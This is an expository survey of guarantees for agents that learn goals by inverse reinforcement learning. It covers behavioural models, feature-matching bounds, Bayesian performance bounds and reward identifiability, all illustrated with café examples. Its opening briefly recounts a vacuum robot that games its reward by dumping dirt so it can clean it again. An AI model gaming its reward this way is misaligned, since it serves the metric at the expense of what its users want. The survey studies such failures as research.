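# How Strong Are Alignment Guarantees for Agents That Learn Goals by Inverse Reinforcement Learning?

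## How an agent infers goals from behaviour, and what a guarantee must state

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and the machine searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Getting the reward function right is hard. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up.

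An IRL agent starts without a reward function. It watches a person, the demonstrator, infers a reward function that would account for the person's behaviour, and acts on that inference. The approach appeals to people who worry about machines pursuing the wrong objective, and researchers have proved many theorems about when it works. These theorems vary greatly in strength, for two main reasons. First, the evidence an agent learns from can mislead it. Second, a proof that the agent achieves "what the person wants" in one sense can fail for a stricter sense.

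### The decision problem

Nearly all of this work describes the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines an MDP by its states, actions, a distribution over starting states, the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward function, a time horizon and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

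Suppose a person at home wants a drink. They can make tea, which has a reward of 1 and ends the example. Or they can walk to a café, which has a reward of 0 but puts them in a new state, where they can order coffee (reward 2) or juice (reward 1). A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. For example, "walk, then order coffee" is a policy.

The discount factor, γ, shrinks a reward for every step of waiting. If γ is 0.9, coffee at the café is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to a person still at home, against 1 for tea, so the optimal policy is to walk to the café. If γ is 0.4, the coffee is worth only 0.8, so the optimal policy is to stay home and make tea. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best available policy. With γ at 0.9, making tea has a regret of 0.8. Walking to the café and ordering juice has a regret of 0.9, because the juice is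 no better than the tea and comes a step later.

### From behaviour back to reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the inverse of this problem. A later review, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, reproduces their statement of it. The task is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it could sense where needed, and a model of the environment if available. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, treats as standard a version in which the data are a fixed log of states, actions and next states, without rewards.

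Ng and Russell favoured inferring a person's reward function over copying their behaviour because, they argued, the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a phrase that Jordan Alexander quotes in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). If a café runs out of coffee, a robot that has only memorised "walk to the café and order coffee" has nothing to go on, while one that has learned how much the person values each drink can still choose sensibly.

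Many reward functions fit any one pattern of behaviour, as Ng and Russell recognised. An observer must also start with an assumption, called the behavioural model, about how a person's reward function produces the choices the observer sees.

### Three behavioural models

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) finds that most IRL algorithms rely on one of three models of the demonstrator's behaviour. The simplest is that the demonstrator is optimal, as Ng and Russell assumed. Under this model, if a person orders coffee at a café, coffee must be worth at least as much to them as juice. If they order juice the next day, the two drinks must be worth exactly the same. People vary their orders and make mistakes, so this model is a brittle way to infer what they value.

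A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses better actions more often, but not always. Write Q(s, a) for the value of action a in state s, meaning its immediate reward plus the discounted reward that follows if the person acts optimally from then on. The probability of choosing a is then

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q(s, b))

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in that state. The number β is the rationality parameter. At the café nothing follows the order, so the values are just the rewards, 2 for coffee and 1 for juice. With β equal to 1, the probability of coffee is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. Only the gap of 1 between the drinks matters here; rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same figure. With β at 0 the person might as well toss a coin, and with β at 5 they order coffee more than 99% of the time. At β = 1 they order juice about 27% of the time and lose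 1 each time they do, so their average regret is 0.27 per order.

The formula can also be used to infer rewards from choices. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), combined prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. Suppose an observer knows that the reward for one drink is 1 higher than for the other, and thinks coffee and juice are equally likely to be the better drink. One order of coffee raises the probability that coffee is better to 73%, and three in a row raise it to 95%. An order of juice on the fourth day lowers it to 88%. If the observer had assumed that the person always chooses optimally, the four orders together would have ruled out both hypotheses. These percentages assume that β is known, which it isn't for a real person.

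The remaining model, maximum causal entropy, comes from Brian Ziebart's work. Gleave and Toyer describe a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising between actions. The bonus is the entropy of the choice, a measure of how unpredictable it is, multiplied by a weight. Skalse suggests that this model might fit people because someone who knows they make mistakes has reason to avoid plans where a mistake has bad consequences. For example, a traveller may well choose a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections, because the faster route goes badly wrong if they miss one.

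For a single choice with nothing after it, this model and the Boltzmann one agree. With a weight of 1 on the bonus, the café customer still orders coffee 73% of the time. The models differ when one choice leads to another. At home, with γ at 0.9, a Boltzmann-rational person with β at 1 compares 1.8 for walking with 1 for tea, and walks about 69% of the time. The maximum-causal-entropy person also values having a choice at the café. Their expected reward there is 1.73 and the bonus adds 0.58, for a total of 2.31, or 2.08 after discounting, so they walk about 75% of the time. The same tastes therefore lead to different behaviour, and an observer who assumes the wrong model will infer slightly wrong tastes.

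Economists derived the same choice probabilities by assuming that the customer always takes the best option, but that the worth of each option shifts a little from day to day in a way nobody else can see. Kang proves that, with the right scaling, this customer and the one who likes to randomise leave statistically identical records. The distinction still matters for a robot meant to help, because always serving coffee is an improvement if the juice was a slip, but not if the customer really felt like juice that day.

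### Watching and acting

A passive learner watches behaviour and then outputs a reward function. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a passive predictor that sees a person's states and actions and estimates the reward at each step. Its estimates don't affect what the person does next, so a wrong estimate does no harm until somebody uses it.

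Other agents have to act while they are still learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a robot learning to fetch coffee for a person. Its goal should be for the person to have coffee, not to have coffee itself. Watching someone make a cup efficiently is a poor way for it to learn the job. It would learn better if the person explained the steps and showed it where the spare supplies were, while it asked about an unfamiliar button and practised, even if its first attempts failed. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) treats an AI assistant and its user as two players with a shared goal that the assistant cannot observe.

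Guarantees are harder to prove when the agent acts while it learns, because its errors have consequences right away. Its actions also change the evidence it learns from. If a robot puts coffee on the table every morning before the person comes down, the person may drink it out of convenience, and the robot learns little about what they would have chosen. Some errors are also permanent. If the robot starts a fire that destroys the kitchen while learning how someone likes their coffee, it has reached what theorists call a trap, a state from which it cannot recover the lost long-term value.

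### The four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee is a theorem, and a useful one must state four things: what counts as success, by when, with what probability, and under which assumptions. The café example is simple enough for a complete guarantee. The assumptions are that the customer is Boltzmann-rational with β equal to 1, one drink is better than the other by exactly 1, and the orders are independent. If the observer names whichever drink the customer has ordered more often, then after 11 orders the observer will name the better drink with a probability of at least 95%.

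Weakening any of the four parts makes the proof easier:

- Success: an agent that only has to match the customer's average reward can repeat whatever the customer ordered last, and never needs to find out which drink is better.
- Deadline: a proof that promises the right answer only eventually can drop the assumption that the gap is 1, because counting orders settles on the better drink for any gap above zero.
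- Probability: the observer needs 23 orders to be right with 99% probability, but only 7 to be right with 90%.
- Assumptions: if the proof may assume that the customer never makes a mistake, a single order is enough.

The standard of success is the easiest of these to overlook. Skalse notes that inferring a person's real preferences is crucial for understanding what they want, but not essential if the aim is only to imitate them. Both kinds of result can be called "learning the reward".

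The deadline separates two families of theorem. A finite-sample guarantee says that, after a stated amount of data, the error is below a stated size with a stated probability. Theorists usually write the size as ε and the permitted probability of failure as δ, so that the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove guarantees of this form for judging how well a candidate reward function fits a demonstrator's behaviour. For an algorithm that can explore an environment with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the data it needs to learn how the environment behaves grow, leaving aside logarithmic factors, in proportion to

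(H³ · S · A / ε²) × (S + log(1/δ))

Halving the permitted error ε quadruples the data this bound requires, but lowering the permitted failure rate adds little. In an environment with 100 states, cutting that rate from 5% to 0.5% raises the bound by only about 2%, if we ignore the constants and logarithms that the expression leaves out.

An asymptotic guarantee describes only the limit of unlimited data or time. In the café example, the probability of naming the wrong drink goes to zero as orders accumulate, whether the gap between the drinks is 1 or 0.1. But the observer needs 11 orders to reach 95% confidence when the gap is 1, and roughly 1,100 when it is 0.1, because the customer then picks the better drink only 52.5% of the time.

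For agents that act, the usual asymptotic guarantee is about average regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a learner "no-regret" if its regret per step shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows. A robot that served the wrong drink for its first thousand mornings and the right one every morning after that would meet this standard. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong drink does, and it clearly isn't acceptable where the agent may be unable to recover from a single error.

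Skalse's analysis assumes unlimited data throughout, which makes its negative results stronger. If two reward functions would produce the same behaviour forever, an agent cannot distinguish them from a finite record of that behaviour either.

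## Proofs that the agent performs as well as the person it watched

An agent that can't tell two reward functions apart may still perform well under both. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used this idea to prove the oldest positive result about IRL agents. They showed that their algorithm finds a policy that earns nearly as much reward as the demonstrator does, measured by the demonstrator's reward function, even though the algorithm may never find that function.

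### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng assume that a designer can list the features of a situation that might matter, each a number between 0 and 1. For driving, these might include whether the car has just hit something and which lane it is in. The reward in state s is a weighted sum of the features, w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the feature values and w lists the weights. The agent has the features but not the weights. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so the reward at each step lies between −1 and 1.

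A policy's feature expectations, written μ(π), are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy accumulates on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γ · φ(s₁) + γ² · φ(s₂) + …]

Suppose the demonstrator owns a café and is always either serving or cleaning. With γ at 0.9, an owner who only serves has feature expectations of 10 for serving and 0 for cleaning, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An owner who divides the day between the two might have 6 and 4. Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, w · μ(π). If serving has a weight of 0.7 and cleaning 0.3, the second owner's policy is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4.

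The proof takes two lines. Write μ_E for the demonstrator's feature expectations, and suppose the agent finds a policy π whose own feature expectations are within a distance ε of them. Then

|value of the demonstrator's policy − value of π| = |w · (μ_E − μ(π))|

≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖ ≤ 1 × ε

where ‖ ‖ means ordinary straight-line length. The second line uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the fact that weights whose sizes add up to at most 1 also have a length of at most 1. Nothing else about the weights matters, so the bound holds for the demonstrator's real weights, whatever they are. It also holds for a demonstrator who makes mistakes.

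### The algorithm, step by step

To find such a policy, the algorithm builds up a list of candidates:

1. Pick any policy, compute its feature expectations and put it on the list.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

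Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning, since it picks a candidate reward function that would explain why the demonstrator behaved differently from every policy so far. When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the policies on the list has feature expectations within ε of the demonstrator's. The agent follows the mixture by drawing one policy at random at the start of each run and using it throughout.

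In the café, suppose the first policy is to clean all day, which has feature expectations of (0, 10), while the owner's are (6, 4). The weights that favour the owner most reward serving as much as they penalise cleaning, and the margin is about 8.5. The best policy for those weights is to serve all day, which gives (10, 0). No weights now favour the owner over both policies, so the algorithm stops. The agent serves all day with probability 60% and cleans all day with probability 40%.

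This averages out at (6, 4), so the agent's expected reward equals the owner's under every weighting. But the only reward function the algorithm tried penalizes cleaning, which the owner presumably doesn't want, and on four days in ten no customer gets a drink. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't apply to an owner who needs both jobs done every day, because that owner's reward function is not a weighted sum of these two features. Abbeel and Ng also suggest that the designer could inspect the policies on the list and pick an acceptable one, which takes at most k + 1 inspections when there are k features. Here the only options would be a policy that never cleans and a policy that never serves drinks.

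The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still states that matching the features is enough for comparable performance, even if the recovered reward function is wrong.

### How many demonstrations it takes

Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm always stops. The number of rounds it needs grows, leaving aside a logarithmic factor, no faster than k / (ε(1 − γ))². They also had to deal with the fact that nobody knows the demonstrator's feature expectations exactly. The agent estimates them by averaging over m recorded runs, and it is enough to have

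m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

for the agent's policy to come within ε of the demonstrator's value with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The quantity ε(1 − γ) is the permitted loss as a share of 1/(1 − γ), the most reward that anyone could collect.

For the café owner, k is 2. If the agent may lose up to a tenth of the maximum and fail 5% of the time, the formula gives 400 × ln(80), or 1,753 recorded days, which is nearly five years. Halving the permitted loss raises the figure to about 7,000 days, because the error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of recordings. With 20 features instead of two, and the original permitted loss, the figure is about 26,700 days.

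These figures are sufficient but not necessary, and Abbeel and Ng's experiments needed far less data. One used a grid of 128 by 128 squares with 64 features, for which the formula gives roughly 100,000 recorded runs at the same tolerance. The algorithm approached the expert's performance after only a few runs. In a driving simulator, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including one of hitting as many other cars as possible, and the algorithm reproduced all five.

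Some of this need for data is unavoidable, though. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) studies a simpler problem with single choices instead of sequences, where the learner has a finite list of candidate reward functions. Suppose a café customer picks the better of two drinks with probability ½ + 2ε, and only the better drink earns a reward. A robot that serves at random falls short of the customer by 2ε. To get within ε, it has to work out which drink is better, and the number of orders it needs to see grows as 1/ε². The paper proves that no learner can avoid this in general when the demonstrator may be imperfect. If the demonstrator is always optimal, the number grows only as 1/ε. It also grows only as 1/ε for any demonstrator if the robot may bring two drinks and only the better one counts, because the robot no longer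 has to decide between them.

### Outperforming the demonstrator

Abbeel and Ng's bound keeps the agent's value within ε of the demonstrator's in both directions, so an agent that watches a bad driver becomes a bad driver. In 2007, Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* removed the upper limit by assuming that the designer knows the sign of every feature, meaning whether more of it is good or bad. The weights are then all zero or positive, and they add up to 1.

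Syed and Schapire treat learning as a game between the agent and an opponent. The agent chooses a mixture of policies, ψ, and the opponent chooses the weights that make the agent look worst next to the demonstrator. The value of the game is

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E]

v* can't be negative. By von Neumann's minmax theorem, it stays the same if the opponent must choose the weights first. The agent can then reply with the best policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the demonstrator.

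However, v* can be positive. Suppose the café owner daydreams for part of the day and has feature expectations of only (5, 3). An agent that never idles can reach (6, 4), which is better by 1 on both features and therefore by 1 under every weighting the assumption allows. Here v* is 1. Syed and Schapire prove that, with enough data, the agent's value is at least the demonstrator's plus v* minus ε.

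Their algorithm begins with equal weights. In each round it computes the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight away from the features on which that policy compares well with the demonstrator and towards those on which it compares badly. The final agent picks at random among the policies from all the rounds. The number of rounds grows with ln k instead of k ln k. The demonstrations they require also grow only with the logarithm of k. At the tolerance used above, 20 features call for about 12,000 recorded days instead of 26,700, if we ignore errors in the intermediate calculations. (With fewer than nine features Abbeel and Ng's formula gives the lower figure, because its constant is smaller.)

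Syed and Schapire compared their algorithm with Abbeel and Ng's in a driving simulator, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove slowly, tried to hit other cars and often left the road, with 2.23 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm copied this behavior exactly. Syed and Schapire's agent drove at medium speed and never crashed or left the road. When they ran their algorithm with no demonstrator at all, the measured results were the same. So in this case the improvement came from what the designers had put into the features, not from the demonstration.

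Whether that is a success depends on why the demonstrator was crashing. If they were a clumsy driver who wanted to arrive safely, the agent did much better by their own standards, but if they wanted to crash, as in Abbeel and Ng's demonstration, it ignored what they wanted. The theorem excludes that second possibility by assumption. A designer who is unsure whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative. Any departure from the demonstrator then scores worse than the demonstrator under some allowed weighting, so v* drops to zero and the agent goes back to imitating them.

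Another way to outperform a demonstrator is to learn from several imperfect ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires a declared limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, and discards every reward function under which anyone exceeds their limit. The paper proves that if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour, and the limits are tight, then optimal behaviour also scores well under every remaining reward function. It proves a similar result without any near-optimal demonstrator, provided that the limits together rule out every badly wrong reward function. Both results require the limits to be true. If somebody overrates a demonstrator, the real reward function may be discarded.

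### A bound for one particular policy

Designers can use the formulas of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire to calculate how much data is enough in the worst case. A hospital with a robot that has learned to lift patients out of bed needs instead a bound on how bad this robot's policy could be, given the demonstrations it saw. Brown and Niekum (2017) use this example in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and propose that the robot ask for more demonstrations until the bound is low enough.

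Brown and Niekum use Bayesian IRL, with a uniform prior over the feature weights and the assumption that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. They sample several hundred reward functions from the posterior, which favors those that explain the demonstrations well. For each one, they find the optimal policy and calculate how much less reward the robot's policy would get. This difference is the robot's loss if that reward function is the true one. They then report a high quantile of the losses, such as the 95th percentile. Their settings yield 495 losses, so the plain estimate of the 95th percentile would be the 471st smallest. Because the number of samples is limited, they take the 478th instead, to be 95% confident of not underestimating the percentile.

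The method was tested on 200 random 9-by-9 grid worlds with eight kinds of terrain and a perfect demonstrator. The tests evaluated policies from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and compared the method with Syed and Schapire's formula, rearranged to give a bound on the loss.

| Demonstrations | Brown and Niekum's bound (95th percentile) | Syed and Schapire's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
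| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

No policy can lose more than 10 in these worlds, so the older bound is uninformative in all three rows. Brown and Niekum calculate that lowering it to 0.94 would take 23,146 demonstrations. The true loss was at or below their own bound in 98% of cases.

They also used it to rank three driving policies after a single demonstration of safe driving. It put the safe policy first and the one that aimed for other cars last. A worst-case bound that compares only feature totals ranked the safe policy last, because that policy kept to the right-hand lane while the demonstrator had changed lanes at random. Collisions were too rare to affect that comparison much.

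The improvement comes from ignoring reward functions that the posterior makes unlikely, so the bound is reliable only if the posterior is. The method has one percentage for the share of the posterior it covers and another for sampling error, but neither accounts for a wrong prior or a wrong behavioural model. The posterior is especially sensitive to the rationality parameter β, which Brown and Niekum call c. In the previous section, three orders of coffee and one of juice made it 88% likely that the customer preferred coffee, with β set to 1. The same orders give 55% if β is 0.1 and 99.995% if β is 5.

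Brown and Niekum saw the same problem in their grid worlds. When the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time and they set c to 50, which treats the demonstrator as close to perfect, the bound was often lower than the true loss. Values of c above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds that were still tighter than the worst-case one. They knew how noisy their demonstrator was, and they left choosing c for a particular person to future work. Brown and co-authors have since used such bounds to choose what to ask a demonstrator (*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2019) and to judge whether the demonstrations are sufficient (*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

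### Faster rates for entropy-based methods

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart et al., 2008) introduced a probabilistic model of the demonstrator while keeping the performance guarantees of earlier methods. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) derives how quickly this kind of learner improves as the number of demonstrations n grows, when the reward is linear in known features.

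Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the squared error in the estimated weights, counting an error more heavily the more it would change behaviour. They also bound the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's behaviour and the agent's, which measures how much their probability distributions over whole sequences of states and actions differ. Once the amount of data, n, passes a certain minimum, the bounds on the squared error and on the part of the divergence that more data can remove both fall in proportion to 1/n. Earlier bounds on similar measures of error fell only as 1/√n. They also prove that no method can improve on 1/n for the squared error, apart from logarithmic factors, when actions have predictable effects and the demonstrator fits the model.

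In the café example, suppose a customer with β equal to 1 values coffee at 1 more than juice, and an observer estimates this gap from the customer's orders. The estimate is typically off by about 0.23 after 100 orders and by about 0.023 after 10,000. The 1/n rate applies to the squared error, so 100 times as many orders reduce the error itself by a factor of 10.

Abbeel and Ng measured success by the reward that the agent loses, which behaves like the unsquared error. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound on this loss keeps the usual 1/√n rate, so cutting the guaranteed loss to a tenth still takes 100 times as many demonstrations. The bound also requires that the features can express the true reward function. If the demonstrator doesn't fit the model, more data brings the agent's behaviour towards the closest match that the model allows, which may not be very close.

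### Missing features and new environments

Except for the results from Chakraborty and Ma and from Kim and colleagues, the guarantees in this section depend on a designer's list of features. Suppose the café owner always asks about allergies before serving, but no feature records this. An agent can match the owner's serving and cleaning perfectly without ever asking. Watching for another thousand days won't help, because the algorithm uses only the feature values from the recordings.

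The theorems do allow the features to omit a small part of the reward. Abbeel and Ng note that the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest part omitted. In Syed and Schapire's theorem, an omission worth up to x at each step adds 2x/(1 − γ) to the permitted loss. With γ at 0.9, an omission of 0.05 adds 1, a tenth of the most that the café owner could earn. Leaving out an allergic reaction is surely an omission of around 0.5, which adds 10 and makes the guarantee worthless, because the permitted loss is then at least as large as the most the owner could earn.

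A cautious designer could define a separate feature for every combination of state and action. Abbeel and Ng point out that these features can express any reward function. With 100 states and five actions, there are 500 features. At the earlier tolerance, Abbeel and Ng's formula requires about 990,000 demonstrations and Syed and Schapire's requires about 17,800. But to match all 500 features, the agent must take every action in every state as often as the demonstrator does, so it is copying the demonstrator and the inferred reward function is no longer needed.

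The early proofs also assume perfect knowledge of how the environment responds to actions. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) lists this among the assumptions of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire. Syed and Schapire sketch a way to learn these responses from the demonstrations, by treating any action the demonstrator rarely took as if it led to a dead end. The number of demonstrations needed then grows with the cube of the number of states.

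Even with perfect knowledge, the guarantee covers only the environment in which the agent matched the demonstrator. In the owner's café every coffee comes in a ceramic cup, so "the customer has coffee" and "the customer has a ceramic cup" always have the same feature expectations. An algorithm can put all the weight on the cup and still match the owner exactly. If the agent then moves to a stall that serves coffee in paper cups, the best policy under those weights is to hand out empty ceramic cups.

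## Proofs about which reward functions behaviour can reveal

In the owner's café, a reward for coffee and a reward for ceramic cups lead to the same behaviour, so an algorithm could watch the owner forever without learning which one is right. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would single it out, assuming the behavioural model is correct. Reward functions generally aren't identifiable from behaviour in a single environment. This weakens Ng and Russell's argument for learning rewards instead of copying behaviour, because a robot can only rely on a learned reward function in a new environment if it is the right one.

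### Potential shaping

Suppose a person is always either at home or at a café, and at each step can stay put or go to the other place. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The table gives two possible reward functions for this person, with the long-run value of each choice if they act optimally afterwards.

| Choice | Café reward | Long-run value | Homeward reward | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
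| At home: stay | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| At home: walk to the café | 0 | 9 | −9 | 9 |
| At the café: stay | 1 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| At the café: go home | 0 | 8.1 | 10 | 18.1 |

Under the café reward, the person likes sitting in the café, while under the homeward reward they love going home and hate the walk to the café. Under both rewards, though, walking to the café is 0.9 better than staying at home, and staying at the café is 1.9 better than leaving. An optimal person therefore walks to the café and stays there under either reward. A Boltzmann-rational person with β equal to 1 also behaves the same way under both, setting out from home 71% of the time and staying at the café 87% of the time.

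The homeward reward is the café reward after potential shaping, a transformation that Ng, Harada and Russell studied in 1999. Pick any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and let

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that follows. Here Φ is 0 at home and −10 at the café, so going home gains 0.9 × 0 − (−10) = 10. Over a sequence of steps these changes cancel, because whatever the person gains on entering a state they lose, after discounting, on the next step. All that remains is −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every plan that starts there. The proof that Kang gives for the maximum-causal-entropy model is just as short: shaping moves the values of all the actions in a state by the same amount, and choice probabilities depend only on the gaps between them.

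### What each behavioural model reveals

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much remains unknown when the demonstrator fits the maximum-causal-entropy model. Choose any number v(s) for each state. They prove that exactly one reward function produces the observed policy π and has v as its long-run value:

f(s, a) = λ · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

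where λ is the weight on the bonus for randomising, T gives the probability of each next state, and the sum runs over next states. Behaviour determines the first term and says nothing about v. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) of them. In the café example there are four rewards and two observable probabilities, which leaves two numbers free. With 100 states and five actions, 100 of the 500 numbers stay free however long anyone watches.

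Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extended the analysis to Boltzmann-rational demonstrators and to rewards that depend on how an action turns out. For both noisy models, behaviour determines the reward function up to potential shaping and a change they call S′-redistribution, in which the rewards for different outcomes of an action vary but their average stays the same. Suppose a café's machine burns one cup in four. A customer who gets a reward of 2 from a good cup and −2 from a burnt one averages 1 per cup, as does a customer who gets 1 from either, so the two order equally often.

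An optimal demonstrator reveals less, because their choices show which actions are best but not by how much. Someone who always orders coffee may find tea almost as good or undrinkable. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward function that gives the same reward for everything also fits, since it makes all behaviour optimal. If people make mistakes that follow the assumed formula, an observer learns more from them, because the rate at which they pick the worse drink shows how much worse it is.

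### Harmless at home, harmful elsewhere

None of this matters if the robot works in the environment where it learned, with the same discount factor. Skalse proves that, under both noisy models, every reward function that fits the behaviour ranks all policies in the same order as the true one, so a robot that optimises any of them does what the person wants. With an optimal demonstrator, the compatible reward functions all have the same optimal policies if the observer sees every optimal action, but they can rank the other policies differently. For example, a robot that has only seen someone order coffee can't infer what to bring instead if it can't make coffee.

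Suppose the person has the café reward, but the robot has learned the homeward reward and plans with γ at 0.5. Going home earns 10 immediately, while walking back loses 9 in exchange for later benefits that now count for much less. The robot's best plan is therefore to take the person home and keep them there, even though the person, at the same discount factor, would still want to go to the café and stay. A change in the dynamics, which are how the environment responds to actions, can cause a similar problem. If somebody locks the café door, the robot pushes at it all day, because each attempt to go home earns 10 and sitting down earns only 2.

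Skalse proves that if the dynamics of the two environments differ even slightly, some compatible reward functions are as far apart in the new environment as his measure of distance allows. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. This happens because the potential can be as large as you like. If Φ at the café is −1,000 instead of −10, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.89 makes it best to go home and stay there.

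Redistribution also causes problems when the environment changes. At a café that burns every cup, the two customers above get rewards of −2 and 1, but we can't tell them apart from their earlier orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the dynamics change, a compatible reward function can have any average reward in the new environment. This result requires rewards that depend on the outcome. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute, though potential shaping remains.

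These proofs cover worst cases. They show that terrible reward functions fit the data, not that an algorithm would pick one. An algorithm that favours small rewards, for example, is unlikely to choose a potential of −1,000. But the robot's goal then depends on its designers' preference for small rewards, which may not match the person's tastes.

### Watching the person in more than one setting

Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour in two settings can identify a reward function up to an added constant, which never affects behaviour. The settings share the reward function but have different discount factors or different environment dynamics. Each setting alone leaves one number per state undetermined. Because the reward function is the same in both, these numbers must satisfy one equation for every state and action. The observer can identify the reward function, up to the constant,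 if these equations force the numbers in at least one setting to be equal across all states.

The café example shows how the proof works. Suppose the observer sees the person with γ at 0.9 and again at 0.5. Any change to the reward function that is invisible in both settings must be a potential shaping for both, with a potential Φ for 0.9 and another, Ψ, for 0.5. Then:

1. Staying at home changes by −0.1 · Φ(home) in one setting and −0.5 · Ψ(home) in the other. These must match, so Φ(home) = 5 · Ψ(home).
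2. Staying at the café gives Φ(café) = 5 · Ψ(café) in the same way.
3. Walking to the café requires 0.9 · Φ(café) − Φ(home) = 0.5 · Ψ(café) − Ψ(home). After substituting from the first two steps, this becomes Ψ(café) = Ψ(home).

The potential is therefore the same in both places, so the only change that behaviour cannot reveal is adding the same amount to every reward. This rules out the homeward reward, because a person who had it would behave differently at 0.5.

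Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into an exact test. Two settings identify the reward function up to a constant if and only if the matrix of the equations has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. The rank is the number of independent equations. The café example has two states and its matrix has rank 3, so it passes.

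Some pairs of settings don't identify the reward. Suppose a person eats at a café on weekdays and a canteen at weekends, whatever they order. Watching them under any number of discount factors won't show which place they prefer, because nothing they do affects where they eat next. Cao and colleagues also warn that when the equations only just meet the condition for identifying the reward, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities become large errors in the reward. For example, discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89 could identify a reward in theory, but the observer would need very precise data.

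This assumes that the person's tastes are the same in both settings, and that the observer knows the discount factors and how noisy the choices are. Amin and Singh studied an experimenter who designs the environments. An experimenter who can build any environment needs only a few to remove all the ambiguity that experiments can remove. If only certain environments are possible, the simple rule of picking the most informative one each time gets close to the best result for a given number of trials.

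### Restricting the reward function

Economists have usually dealt with the problem by assuming that they already know the reward for one action in every state. Kang sets out the proof, which goes back to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Call the known action the anchor, and suppose that its reward is 0 and that λ is 1:

1. The ratio between the probability of an action and that of the anchor shows how much more the action is worth than the anchor.
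2. Since the anchor earns nothing itself, its value comes entirely from what follows. This gives the equation V(s) = γ · E[V(s′)] − log π(anchor | s), where the expectation E is over the states that follow the anchor. With γ below 1, the equation has exactly one solution V.
3. Subtracting the discounted future value from the value of each action leaves its reward.

In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, which has a known price. Human tastes often have no comparable known value. If the observer assumes that staying at home and leaving the café are each worth 0, the method returns the café reward even if the person has the homeward reward, because both rewards produce the same behaviour. The wrong reward causes no problems until the environment changes.

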